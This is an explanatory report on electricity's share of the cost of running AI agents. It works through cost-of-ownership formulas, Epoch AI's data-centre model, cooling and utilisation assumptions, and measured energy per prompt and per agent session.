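# How much energy prices drive the cost of running AI agents

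## What running an AI agent costs, and how the cost is counted

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, looks at the result, and repeats these steps until it finishes the task. A typical coding agent takes a bug report, finds the fault, edits the files and runs the tests. The computing happens in data centres on AI chips, which are specialised processors such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and these use a lot of electricity.

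How much the price of electricity affects the cost of an agent's work depends on electricity's share of that cost. If the share is large, cheap power could lead people to run many more agents, and a tax on power could hold their numbers down. The share depends on whose cost is counted, because the owner of the chips, the company that rents them and the person who uses the agent all pay different amounts for different things.

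### From electricity to a finished task

Data centres keep AI chips in cabinets called racks. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so the building also needs pumps, chillers and fans, which use electricity too.

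The chips use electricity to read and write tokens, units of text that are each about three-quarters of an English word. Running a trained model is called inference, as distinct from training, which creates the model. During inference, the chip first reads the input and then writes the output one token at a time. The energy for one request is roughly the hardware's power multiplied by the seconds it spends reading and writing, with a mark-up for the building's overhead. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) builds its estimates this way.

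An agent's steps are made up of tokens. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for running language models, describes one turn of an agent. The model reads its context (its instructions, the tools it may call and everything that has happened so far), reasons, and then acts by calling a tool or writing a reply. An outsider sees only the action, which is the smallest part of the turn when the model writes out its reasoning.

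Unlike a chatbot, an agent works through a task in a series of steps. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the software has to resend the whole history at every step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that carries all earlier prompts and replies forward unchanged into each round.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 500 tokens written by the model and 1,500 returned by a tool. The first step reads 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the third 14,000. After 50 steps the model has written 25,000 tokens and read 2.95 million, whereas a single chat question might use a thousand in total. After 100 steps it has written 50,000 and read 10.9 million, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the tokens read. *From LLM Inference to Agentic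 Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that total input grows with the square of the number of turns.

A server can avoid reprocessing all of this text by storing the intermediate results of what it has already processed, a technique called prefix caching, and processing only the new part. Caching works well for agents that only add to the end of their history, but Chang and colleagues point out that it mostly fails for agents that reorder or rewrite their context at each turn. The stored results also take up scarce memory on the chip. Caching makes the cost grow more slowly than the raw token count, though Bai and colleagues found that input was the main driver of cost for coding agents even with caching switched on.

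### The cost formula

An owner of AI chips pays some costs once and others continuously. To add them up, an accountant turns the one-off costs into yearly ones and divides by the year's output:

> cost per token = (annualised cost of chips, network and building + staff and upkeep + electricity) ÷ tokens produced in the year

The industry calls the sum in the brackets total cost of ownership and usually states it per chip-hour, which is one AI chip available for one hour.

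**Chips and buildings.** If a piece of equipment costs $1,000 and lasts five years, the simplest yearly figure is $200. This is straight-line depreciation, and it leaves something out. The buyer either borrowed the $1,000 and owes interest, or had it and gave up what it would have earned elsewhere. The capital recovery factor covers both the wear and the money. For a yearly interest or discount rate d and a life of L years it is

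> capital recovery factor = d(1 + d)^L ÷ [(1 + d)^L − 1]

At 7% interest over five years, the capital recovery factor is 0.2439. UL's *Capital Recovery Factor*, a help page for energy-modelling software, explains that five yearly payments of $243.90 pay off a $1,000 loan at 7%. On average, about $44 of each payment is interest. Data-centre accounting has used this method since at least 2007, when *A Simple Model for Determining True Total Cost of Ownership*, by Koomey, Brill and colleagues, applied it to a computing centre for banks. The paper described the factor as the return of the investment plus a return on it. Epoch AI's cost model of a large American AI data centre now uses 0.24 for servers and network and 0.13 for the building, which lasts longer.

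The assumed life of the chips greatly affects energy's share of the cost. At the same 7%, the $1,000 machine costs $381 a year if it lasts three years and $186 if it lasts seven, while its yearly electricity bill stays the same. Two analysts who agree on everything about power can therefore report quite different energy shares only because one expects chips to go out of date sooner.

**Staff, upkeep and other costs.** Epoch AI's list includes maintenance, wages, property taxes, water and land. Land does not wear out, so the model counts only the cost of the money tied up in it. Most of these costs are small, but leaving them out overstates electricity's share of the total.

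**Electricity.** This term is a plain product:

> electricity cost = power draw × PUE × utilisation × hours × price per kilowatt-hour

With Epoch AI's inputs, electricity for one kilowatt of computing equipment costs about $590 a year. The inputs are a PUE of 1.14, utilisation of 71%, and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is an average of US industrial prices weighted towards the states that have the data centres.

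PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by what its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the electricity reached the computers, while at 1.5 cooling and electrical losses add 50% to what the computers use. Koomey and colleagues assumed 2.0 in 2007. The average in this year's industry survey is 1.52, or 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight, and new large sites routinely report 1.3 or less, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). Google reports an average of 1.09 across its data centres in 2025. Moving the same computers from a building at 1.52 to one at 1.09 would cut their electricity bill by 28%, as much as a 28% lower electricity price would.

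Utilisation is the fraction of capacity in use over time. Higher utilisation raises the electricity bill because busy chips draw more power, but it also spreads the fixed costs of the chips, the building and the guards over more tokens. The second effect is usually much larger.

Utilisation also depends on how many requests a chip serves at once. To write each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) from its memory. One read can serve a whole batch of requests, so chip time per token falls as the batch grows, until the speed of the chip's arithmetic becomes the limit (Erdil 2025, *Inference Economics of Language Models*). A chip with few requests therefore spends more time on each token. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) identifies the rate at which requests arrive as the factor that public cost calculators miss.

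NLR's *Simple Levelized Cost of Energy (LCOE) Calculator Documentation*, from a US national laboratory, calculates the cost of a power station's output in the same way. It multiplies capital cost by the recovery factor, adds upkeep, divides the total by the hours the plant actually runs, and then adds fuel. In an AI data centre, electricity takes the place of fuel and tokens take the place of kilowatt-hours.

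*Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hourly cost of an Nvidia A800, an older data-centre GPU. The card costs 120,000 yuan, or about $17,000, which comes to 64 cents an hour with straight-line depreciation over three years. Annual maintenance at 3% of the purchase price adds 6 cents an hour. Electricity adds a little over 8 cents, assuming a power draw of 0.4 kilowatts, a PUE of 1.5 and a price of one yuan per kilowatt-hour. The total is about 79 cents an hour. The calculation leaves out the rest of the server, networking, staff and financing, so it is more useful as an exercise than as an estimate of what a real data centre pays.

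The cost per token is the GPU's hourly cost divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. If that GPU produced 1,000 tokens a second (an invented figure), it would make 3.6 million an hour at about 22 cents per million, of which a bit over 2 cents would be electricity. At 250 tokens a second, the cost would be 87 cents per million. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) calculates its costs the same way, and warns that they hold only for an owner with enough work to keep the machine busy. Otherwise it may be cheaper to pay someone else.

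### Three totals

"What it costs to run an agent" can refer to three sums, and electricity is a different share of each.

The first is the data-centre owner's cost, the quantity in the formula above. In the A800 sum electricity is about 11% of it.

The second is the price of a rented chip-hour. Most companies that run AI models rent at least some of their chips from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Alibaba. The rent has to cover the owner's cost, the hours when nobody rents the machine, sales and support, and a profit. Zhuang and colleagues found cloud companies charging between $2.82 and $5.64 an hour for computing comparable to their GPU, which cost 79 cents an hour. The same 8 cents of electricity is 3% of the lower price and 1.5% of the higher one.

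The third total is the user's bill. A business that reaches a model over the internet normally pays per million tokens, at one rate for input and another for output, and owns no equipment. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) compares this with a business running a model itself and paying by the GPU-hour. The per-token price has to cover the seller's chips, researchers and training runs, plus whatever margin the market allows. An agent's bill also includes charges that a chatbot's does not. Chang and colleagues count the sandbox (a sealed-off computer where the agent can run code safely) and the fees for web searches, which for some tool-heavy agents come to more than the tokens. Each of these raises the bill but adds little electricity use, or at least little that the user could trace.

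These layers can merge. A company that owns its data centres and sells its own models pays no rent, and someone who runs a free model on a home computer is both owner and user. Any statement about "the energy share" therefore needs to specify the total it is a share of.

### The share rule

Most calculations of how energy prices affect the cost of running agents use one rule. If electricity is a share s of a cost, and the price of electricity changes by x% while everything else stays the same, that cost changes by s times x%.

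Electricity is 11% of the cost of owning an A800, so doubling its price (x = 100) raises the owner's cost by 11%, from 79 cents an hour to about 87. Cutting the price by a quarter saves less than 3%. Free electricity would save 11%, the most any price cut can save with the same equipment and the same work. For a renter paying Amazon's price of $5.08 an hour in the same comparison, a doubling adds less than 2%, and only if Amazon passes the increase on. Pass-through is the part of a seller's cost change that reaches the buyer's price. It can be full, partial or zero, so any calculation of the user's bill from the owner's electricity share assumes a pass-through rate, even if it doesn't state one.

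The rule also assumes that nothing else changes when the price of electricity does. Owners facing higher prices can buy more efficient chips or run their existing ones at lower power, so the rule somewhat overstates the harm of a large price rise. It understates the gain from a large fall, because when electricity is nearly free, buying cheaper, less efficient chips may save money. Some of the other costs also depend on power use. A chip that draws more power needs more transformers and cooling equipment, which the formula counts as building costs.

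Which costs to count also depends on the decision. A company considering building a data centre has to recover every term in the formula. Someone who already owns an idle machine needs to cover only the marginal running cost, mainly electricity and upkeep, so electricity can be most of the total. An electricity price that hardly matters to the builder of a new site can therefore still determine whether an old chip is worth running.

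### The price of power and its availability

The formula assumes that power is available to buy, but often it isn't yet. A data centre that needs hundreds of megawatts may wait years for a grid connection, and the price per kilowatt-hour is irrelevant during that wait. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), data-centre operators report limited power availability and rising costs as separate problems.

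*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Based on Epoch AI's inputs, the electricity for that month would cost about $5 million. An owner whose power connection comes a month late loses less than the full $200 million, because most of the revenue still comes later and the chips, the most expensive part, typically arrive at the end of construction. Still, the paper estimates that a year's delay would cost an American data centre of that size more over its lifetime than a doubling of the electricity price.

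The availability of power can also limit computing at a national scale. Epoch AI's guide forecasts that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of US power capacity but about 90% of Britain's, so Britain could not host that much computing on its present grid at any electricity price.

This makes it hard to tell why builders act as they do. A company that puts its data centre beside a gas field in Texas may want cheap electricity, or it may want electricity by next year. A company that pays far above the market rate for generators on its own land may still care a good deal about cost, if it has worked out that waiting for the grid would cost more.

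## Models of what an AI data centre costs to own and run

Epoch AI has estimated, item by item, the yearly cost of owning and running a hypothetical data centre with 1 gigawatt of capacity for computing equipment. The estimate assumes that a large American cloud company owns the data centre, that it runs on grid power, and that every server is an Nvidia GB200 NVL72. The total is $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. Epoch AI built on Amelia Michael's model of a data centre a tenth of the size, from *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* by GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy. That model came to $10.8 million per megawatt. Epoch AI scaled it up, switched to the newer servers and updated some of the prices.

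### Servers, buildings and the smaller lines

Epoch AI estimates the cost of servers by multiplying the number of NVL72 servers that 1 gigawatt can power by a price from the industry analysts SemiAnalysis. It treats the rest of the cluster's cost as networking.

Epoch AI's test of the servers' lifespan can be used to estimate the cost of servers and network. The whole data centre would cost about $13 billion a year if the IT equipment lasted three years, and about $7 billion if it lasted seven. The $6 billion gap comes entirely from this equipment, because no other cost depends on its lifespan. At any interest rate from 7% to 10%, the capital recovery factor is about 0.196 lower for seven years than for three, so the gap implies roughly $30 billion of equipment. Because the two totals are rounded, the equipment's price could be anywhere from about $25 billion to $36 billion. The bottom of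 that range fits best, because the $8.5 billion annual total also has to cover the other costs. At $26 billion and Epoch AI's capital recovery factor of 0.24, servers and network cost about $6.2 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of the total.

Epoch AI takes the building's price from a construction cost index published by the consultancy Turner & Townsend, averaged across the main US markets, and adds 7–10% for liquid cooling. It sizes the substations based on a Virginia utility's practice and includes the cost of fibre cable to the nearest other data centres. It multiplies the building's price by 0.13 to get a yearly cost.

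Another Epoch AI estimate, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, puts a typical large site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. If "server power" excludes network switches and management computers, which need about 14% on top, a site with 1 gigawatt for all its IT equipment has room for fewer servers. It would then cost about $26 billion for hardware and $12 billion for everything else, or $6.3 billion and $1.6 billion a year. Electricity brings the annual total to $8.5 billion before any spending on staff, upkeep or taxes, so the hub's capital costs are probably a little higher than those in the annual model. The two estimates agree well enough to trust the proportions.

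Maintenance, staff, land, tax and water make up the rest of the cost, probably a few hundred million dollars a year. Epoch AI estimates staff costs from a consultancy's headcount and wages on a job-search site. For land, it uses the ratio of acres to megawatts at 18 large data centres. It estimates water costs from average water use at AI data centres and the average US commercial price.

The tax estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI sets sales tax at zero because most states exempt data-centre equipment, and it estimates property-tax discounts from incomplete public records. An illustrative 6% sales tax on $26 billion of servers would cost the owner $1.6 billion up front, equivalent to about $370 million a year, which is more than the owner would save if the price of electricity halved.

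### The electricity bill

One gigawatt is a million kilowatts. Epoch AI's inputs for PUE, utilisation and price then give the yearly bill:

> 1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = $591 million

That is 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours and 7% of the $8.5 billion. If every other line stays where it is, a change in the price of power has these effects:

| Price of electricity | Electricity, $ billion a year | Total, $ billion a year | Change in total | Energy share of owner's cost |
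|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 7.9 | −7% | 0% |
| Halved (4.17 cents) | 0.30 | 8.2 | −3.5% | 4% |
| As modelled (8.34 cents) | 0.59 | 8.5 | none | 7% |
| Doubled (16.7 cents) | 1.18 | 9.1 | +7% | 13% |
| Tripled (25 cents) | 1.77 | 9.7 | +14% | 18% |

Cheaper electricity can cut the total cost by at most 7%, but there is no limit to how much a higher price can add. Electricity's share of the total also rises with its price, so if an owner already pays 16.7 cents per kilowatt-hour and the price doubles again, the total would rise by 13%.

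Prices on the American grid cover most of this range. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) uses 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for Houston and 18.5 cents for southeastern California. At those prices, Epoch AI's data centre would cost $8.3 billion a year in Houston and $9.2 billion in California, or 11% more. This comparison holds the costs of the building, taxes and wages constant, although they differ between the two places.

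A single price per kilowatt-hour also simplifies how utilities charge. As Newkirk and colleagues describe, a utility bills a customer for the capacity it reserves as well as the energy it uses. A data centre that runs well below its capacity spreads the capacity charge over fewer kilowatt-hours, so its average price rises and its bill falls by less than the formula predicts.

### Where the power goes, and what cooling costs

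At peak operation, an AI data centre draws 2.44 watts for each watt its GPUs use, according to a breakdown by Epoch AI based mostly on Nvidia's specifications for the GB200. Processors, memory and links inside the server add 53% to the GPUs' power draw. Switches and other IT equipment add 14% to the serv' total, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 40% to the combined total.

The 40% is much more than the 14% implied by the PUE in the cost model. One describes the site at full load and the other a whole year. An owner has to buy power and cooling equipment that can cope with the peak, but pays for electricity over the average. Replacing 40% with 14%, and leaving the split among the IT equipment alone, gives a rough yearly breakdown of the $591 million:

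| Part of the data centre | Share of power at peak | Share over a year | Electricity, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 41% | 50% | 297 |
| Rest of the servers | 22% | 27% | 158 |
| Other IT equipment | 9% | 11% | 64 |
| Cooling, losses, lighting | 29% | 12% | 73 |

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that less than half of an AI data centre's power reaches the chips, while Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, puts the GPUs' share at 50% to 60% in the largest data centres. These figures seem to conflict, but Ostrovsky's matches the peak column and Ritchie's roughly matches the yearly one. On either figure, the GPUs' own electricity is only 3% to 4% of the owner's cost.

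Electricity for cooling costs at most $73 million a year, or under 1% of the $8.5 billion total. The $73 million covers all the overhead, which is 12% of the electricity bill and mostly cooling. There is also little left to save. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that American AI facilities had an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024 and will average 1.136 in 2030. In an old-fashioned building with a PUE of 1.52, the simple average in Uptime Institute's survey, overhead would cost about $270 million a year, or 3% of a slightly larger total.

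The cooling equipment costs more than the power it uses. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the price of a data centre at $4.5 million per NVL72 rack, including $3 million for the rack itself, $530,000 for electrical systems, and $380,000 (8%) for liquid cooling and other climate equipment. At Epoch AI's annual cost factor of 0.13 for buildings, that cooling equipment costs $49,000 a year. The rack's electricity costs $105,000 a year, and if 12% of that goes on overhead, including cooling, cooling power costs at most $13,000. Cooling equipment and power together make up less than 6% of the rack's annual cost of about $1.1 million, calculated by the same method.

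A cold climate therefore reduces only the smaller of two small costs, and saves the owner the cost of any chiller capacity that can be left out.

### How far the assumptions move the share

Electricity is 4.5% of the $13 billion total cost if the servers last three years, and 8.4% of the $7 billion total if they last seven.

The assumed life of the servers affects the annual cost far more than the price of power does. Cutting it to three years adds about $4.5 billion a year. Electricity would have to reach about 72 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than eight times the modelled price, to add as much.

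There is little evidence on how long AI servers last. Smith and colleagues assume five years, in line with two market-research firms. They also test four years, because some industry experts describe high early failure rates and lives of one to three years, but they cite clear cases of AI servers running for longer than five. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* adds that owners can move ageing chips to less demanding work, which would extend their useful life even when newer chips arrive every year. Three years is probably too low an average, though nobody has yet run a large fleet of GB200s long enough to know.

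**Idle capacity.** Epoch AI's 71% is an average of four estimates of how hard data centres run, based on electricity use rather than how much work the chips did. Servers that answer users' requests (inference servers) may do much less work than 71% suggests, because operators buy enough machines for the busiest hours and many sit idle the rest of the time. After hearing from several industry experts, Smith and colleagues lowered their estimate for inference servers to 20% of maximum computing by 2030, against 80% for training. They say that no measured data confirm the 20% estimate.

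A waiting server still uses power. Smith and colleagues calculate average power by weighting the busy and idle levels by time, with idle servers at 20% of rated power. If a busy server draws its full rating, an inference server that is busy 20% of the time averages:

> 0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 20% = 36% of rated power

Replacing Epoch AI's 71% with that figure cuts the electricity bill to $300 million, under 4% of the total, but tokens still become much more expensive. The data centre does a quarter of the work it would do with servers that are 80% busy, for nearly the same money, so each unit of work costs almost four times as much. Electricity costs about 70% more per unit because idle machines still use power, but most of the increase comes from the capital cost per unit, which quadruples.

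Some of the experts thought that machines kept ready for quick replies might draw half their rated power while idle, but a hardware architect at a large chip company confirmed the 20% figure. If idle machines did draw half, average power use would be 60% of the rated level and the electricity bill would be $500 million, still only 6% of the owner's cost.

**On-site power.** Epoch AI assumes that all the electricity comes from the grid, and notes that on-site generators would probably raise facility costs. Newkirk and colleagues have modelled off-grid power. Their main example is a site in West Texas with 100,000 GPUs and a peak load of about 131 megawatts, where solar panels and batteries alone cover the full load in at least 99% of hours. Electricity there costs 33 cents per kilowatt-hour with a conventional alternating-current design. It costs 27 cents if the power stays as direct current,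 which panels, batteries and chips all use, because the site then avoids the cost and energy losses of inverters. Electricity from small gas plants of 10 to 20 megawatts costs 25 to 30 cents, while the largest gas plants approach grid prices.

A data centre could therefore realistically pay three times the grid price for power. At 27 cents, Epoch AI's data centre would cost about $9.8 billion a year, 16% more than on the grid, and electricity would be 20% of the total. At 33 cents, it would cost about $10.2 billion, 21% more, and electricity would be 23%. Solar and batteries cost much more at some sites, such as a foggy part of northern California, where Newkirk and colleagues find a cost of 61 cents because the system has to last through the longest run of dull days. Electricity there would be more than a third of the owner's cost.

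These estimates are rough because they include Epoch AI's substations, which an off-grid site could do without, and apply a cost worked out for near-constant training to a site that runs at 71%. Nearly all of a solar plant's cost is equipment and financing. Newkirk and colleagues find that changing the interest rate from 3% to 12% moves the cost of solar and storage by 27% to 43%. For a data centre owner with its own solar plant, energy cost is therefore mostly capital cost, and cheaper borrowing would lower the cost of both power and chips.

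**Other chips.** Energy is a smaller share of the total cost when the hardware costs more for each kilowatt it draws. The GB200 equipment in Epoch AI's model works out at about $26,000 per kilowatt. Cheaper hardware would raise the share, as would chips that a company designs itself and gets without paying Nvidia's full margin. Under Michael's older total of $10.8 million per megawatt, the same electricity bill would have been 5.5% of the cost.

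### Why published shares differ

Four other published calculations imply a higher share for electricity, from about 10% to 16%. *The True Cost of GPU Ownership*, by CloudRift, a company whose platform data-centre operators use, adds up the hourly costs of a medium-sized business that buys servers and rents space for them in someone else's building. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate for a site with Nvidia's next generation of chips, where hardware depreciation is six times the $1.3 billion electricity bill. The other two are the rack figures in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* and the A800 calculation in *Beyond Benchmarks*.

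| Estimate | Energy share of the stated total | Price per kWh | Average load | Cost of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7% | 8.34 cents | 71% | Included in the recovery factor |
| *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* | 10%, with Epoch AI's recovery factors | 10 cents, if a rack draws 120 kW all year | Not stated | Added here |
| *Beyond Benchmarks* | 11% | 14 cents | 100% | Left out |
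| CloudRift | 11–16% | 13.41 cents | 100% | 20% interest |
| Digital Citizen | 14% of electricity plus depreciation | 15 cents, if the site runs flat out | 100%, on the same reading | Left out |

Most of the gap comes from the electricity inputs. CloudRift uses the average American commercial price, which is 1.6 times Epoch AI's industrial one. Its PUE of 1.3, typical of an efficient shared building, adds 14% to the bill. It assumes servers draw full power every hour of the year, while Epoch AI assumes 71%, which multiplies the bill by 1.4. Together, these three differences make the electricity for each kilowatt of equipment 2.6 times as expensive as in Epoch AI's model.

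Electricity's share of the cost depends on the assumed electricity price, PUE and utilisation. An eight-GPU server with Nvidia's B200 chips costs CloudRift's operator $21.40 an hour, of which $2.49, or 12%, is electricity. With Epoch AI's inputs, the electricity would cost 97 cents an hour, or 5% of the new total. CloudRift's inputs would raise the electricity bill of Epoch AI's data centre to $1.5 billion, or 16% of the new total.

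Electricity would be an even larger share of the small operator's costs if its financing were less expensive. CloudRift assumes a loan at 20% interest, which adds $4.93 an hour to the cost of the B200 server, about twice the cost of its electricity. If a company paid cash and ignored what that cash could have earned, electricity would be 15% of its costs. *Beyond Benchmarks* also leaves out financing costs. Including 7% interest over the same three years would reduce electricity's share of the A800's hourly cost from 11% to just under 10%.

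The rest of CloudRift's range comes from differences in hardware. Its 16% figure is for an RTX PRO 6000 server, which costs about $15,000 per kilowatt of power draw. The B200 server costs about $26,000 per kilowatt, nearly the same as Epoch AI's equipment.

The Vera Rubin estimate comes from a minor technology site and deserves little weight by itself. It assumes a gigawatt running all year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which costs $1.3 billion. Replacing that figure with Epoch AI's electricity bill of $591 million, while keeping the $7.8 billion of depreciation, lowers electricity's share of the total from 14% to 7%. The higher share comes from the assumed price and load, so it is not evidence that power will matter more for the next chips.

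Some comparisons use a different total. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, from the investment firm Wing VC, compares five years of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, about $1.1 million per rack, with the $5.7 million cost of buying and installing the rack. Electricity is "under a fifth" of that cost, which excludes the cost of capital. The same page gives 18–26% for the "facility bill" of a company that rents space, but that bill covers much more than electricity. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* lists yearly rents for an NVL72 rack that start at $6.6 million. The $105,000 of electricity per year is 1.6% of that rent and about 10% of what the owner pays.

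The remaining disagreement is over the purchase price of a gigawatt. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the broker Bernstein estimated about $35 billion in late 2025, when Nvidia was quoting $50–60 billion. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates $41 billion, about two-thirds of it for IT equipment. If we apply Epoch AI's recovery factors and electricity bill and leave out the smaller running costs, electricity is about 8% of the yearly cost on Bernstein's estimate and 6.6% on Van Nieuwerburgh's. At $60 billion, divided between equipment and buildings in the same way, it is 4.6%.

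Part of that spread comes from different definitions of "a gigawatt". Epoch AI's $44 billion per gigawatt of server power becomes roughly $30 billion per gigawatt when the gigawatt also includes cooling and other overheads, though both figures describe the same kind of building. Dividing an electricity bill for one sort of gigawatt by a construction cost for the other gives a share that is wrong by up to half.

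## Measured electricity use, from frontier servers to old and home machines

Epoch AI's 7% is electricity's share of a whole site's annual cost. Calculating what electricity adds to the cost of one answer or one finished task requires knowing how many kilowatt-hours it used. Google has measured this on its own machines, and outsiders have measured it for models they can run themselves. Outsiders have had to estimate it for the big commercial agents, because no company that sells one has published a measurement.

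### What a figure includes

A single prompt uses little electricity, so researchers state the amount in watt-hours (Wh), thousandths of a kilowatt-hour. Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 Wh. According to *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, the AI chips used 0.14 Wh, idle machines kept in reserve used about a tenth of the total, and other server parts and the building used the rest. When Google counted only active chips in busy machines at its most efficient sites, it got 0.10 Wh, so the broader count was 2.4 times as high for the same prompts.

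Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt is an average for one model. According to Google's method, quoted in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026), Google averaged the energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and took the one that served the middle prompt. A long request to the same model would use more than that.

Bahi records which parts of the system each estimate covers. Of the 132 estimates with an energy value, 127 count the chips but only one fully counts idle capacity. To make the estimates comparable, Bahi multiplies chip-only figures by 1.72 and figures that leave out the building by 1.13. This correction raises Google's narrow estimate from 0.10 Wh to 0.17 Wh, still below Google's broader estimate of 0.24 Wh, because a multiplier can't correct for the unusually busy machines in the narrow sample.

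Academic tests often count even less of the electricity used. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), which compares models on software developers' tasks, tracked only the energy of the process being tested. That leaves out the power the server, which had eight H100 chips, draws when idle, and this also adds to the electricity bill.

### Reading and writing

A request has a reading phase and a writing phase, and they use energy differently. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, measured both on Nvidia's H100 and H200 using the energy counter built into the chips. They describe a request's energy with a simple equation:

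> energy = fixed energy + output tokens × energy per writing step

The fixed part is mostly the energy used to read the prompt. In one test, an H200 served 16 requests at once to a very small model (about one billion parameters), each with a 4,000-token prompt. The batch used 1,190 joules with 10 output tokens per request and 5,930 joules with 512. Energy per output token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72 because the longer answers spread the energy used for reading over more tokens.

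Those two points let us separate the energy used for reading and writing. Each extra token written used about 0.6 joules. Reading used about 69 joules per request, or 0.017 joules per token, so writing a token took about 35 times as much energy as reading one. The price difference is much smaller, with Anthropic charging five times as much for output as for input in January 2026. The 35-fold ratio comes from a tiny model on one chip and counts only the chip's energy, so it won't apply exactly to a frontier model, but Couch cites an analysis that put the ratio at about 15 for prompts of a few thousand tokens.

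Larger models use more energy per token. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should report joules per token, collects results for models of about 65 billion parameters on H100s. The standard version used about 3.5 joules per token. Storing the model's numbers in four bits instead of sixteen cut that to 1.2, and compressing the stored context gave 1.1 in a different set-up. Software choices alone can therefore change electricity use per token threefold, which affects the electricity cost as much as tripling the price of power or cutting it by two-thirds.

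### A million tokens in cents

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, use a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 Wh per output token, which they credit to Epoch AI. At that rate, a million output tokens use 0.1 to 2 kWh, which costs about 1 to 17 cents at 8.34 cents per kWh, the price in Epoch AI's model. Their mid-range figure of 0.0005 Wh per token gives about 4 cents.

Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 5.5 is $4 per million uncached input tokens, according to *WFDB-x* (2026), a paper on translating software with AI agents. If output still costs five times as much as input, a million output tokens cost $20. Electricity would then be under 1% of the price, even at the top of its cost range.

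Electricity is a larger share of the price for cheap models. In January 2026 OpenAI charged 40 cents per million output tokens for GPT-5 nano, and a small model near the bottom of the energy range would use about 1 cent of power to generate them, or 2% of the price. Together AI, a company that hosts open models, charges 88 cents per million tokens for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, according to Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026). At the 1.1 to 3.5 joules per token given in *Position*, the power costs 2.5 to 8 cents, or 3% to 9% of the price, not counting power for the rest of the server and the building.

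### From one prompt to an agent's task

Estimates for chatbots agree quite well. Bahi's reference value for a short answer is 0.34 Wh, and five independent estimates for mainstream chatbots and similar large services fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Ostrovsky puts a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot at about 0.6 Wh, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. At that rate, 200 prompts use one cent's worth of electricity.

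Multiplying a typical prompt's electricity use by the number of prompts gives badly wrong totals, though. In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Nathan Garland and Ryan Heneghan model the AI use of Australian universities. They add 31% to each request's electricity use to cover networking, spare machines and uneven demand, on top of the building's overhead. In their simulation, the 10% of requests that use the most electricity account for about 60% of the total. A prompt can also set off model calls that the user never sees.

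Together, these two effects mean that the simple multiplication misses about 70% of the electricity at present levels of use, and 93% in a 2030 scenario in which universities use agents heavily. The cost is still small. The model university, with 20,000 students, uses 17.3 megawatt-hours a year today (plausible range 3.1 to 47.1), which would cost about $1,400 at Epoch AI's price.

Coding agents belong to that top tenth. *AgentStop* (2026) is the only source here that measured an agent running on hardware the researchers controlled, and it used a modest model on consumer equipment. Its coding agent needed up to 50 or 60 model calls and eight to ten minutes to fix a bug, and a failed attempt used about 3.0 Wh. A failed attempt to answer a question by searching the web used 0.35 Wh.

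Some users of commercial agents have estimated electricity use from their own logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, records the number of tokens in every call. Couch's median session had 24 calls and 592,439 tokens, and he estimates that it used 41 Wh. *The real energy use of agentic AI*, by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather in The Climate Brink, analyzes eight weeks of heavier use, covering 1,138 typed prompts, 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. Hausfather estimates that this used 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh per prompt.

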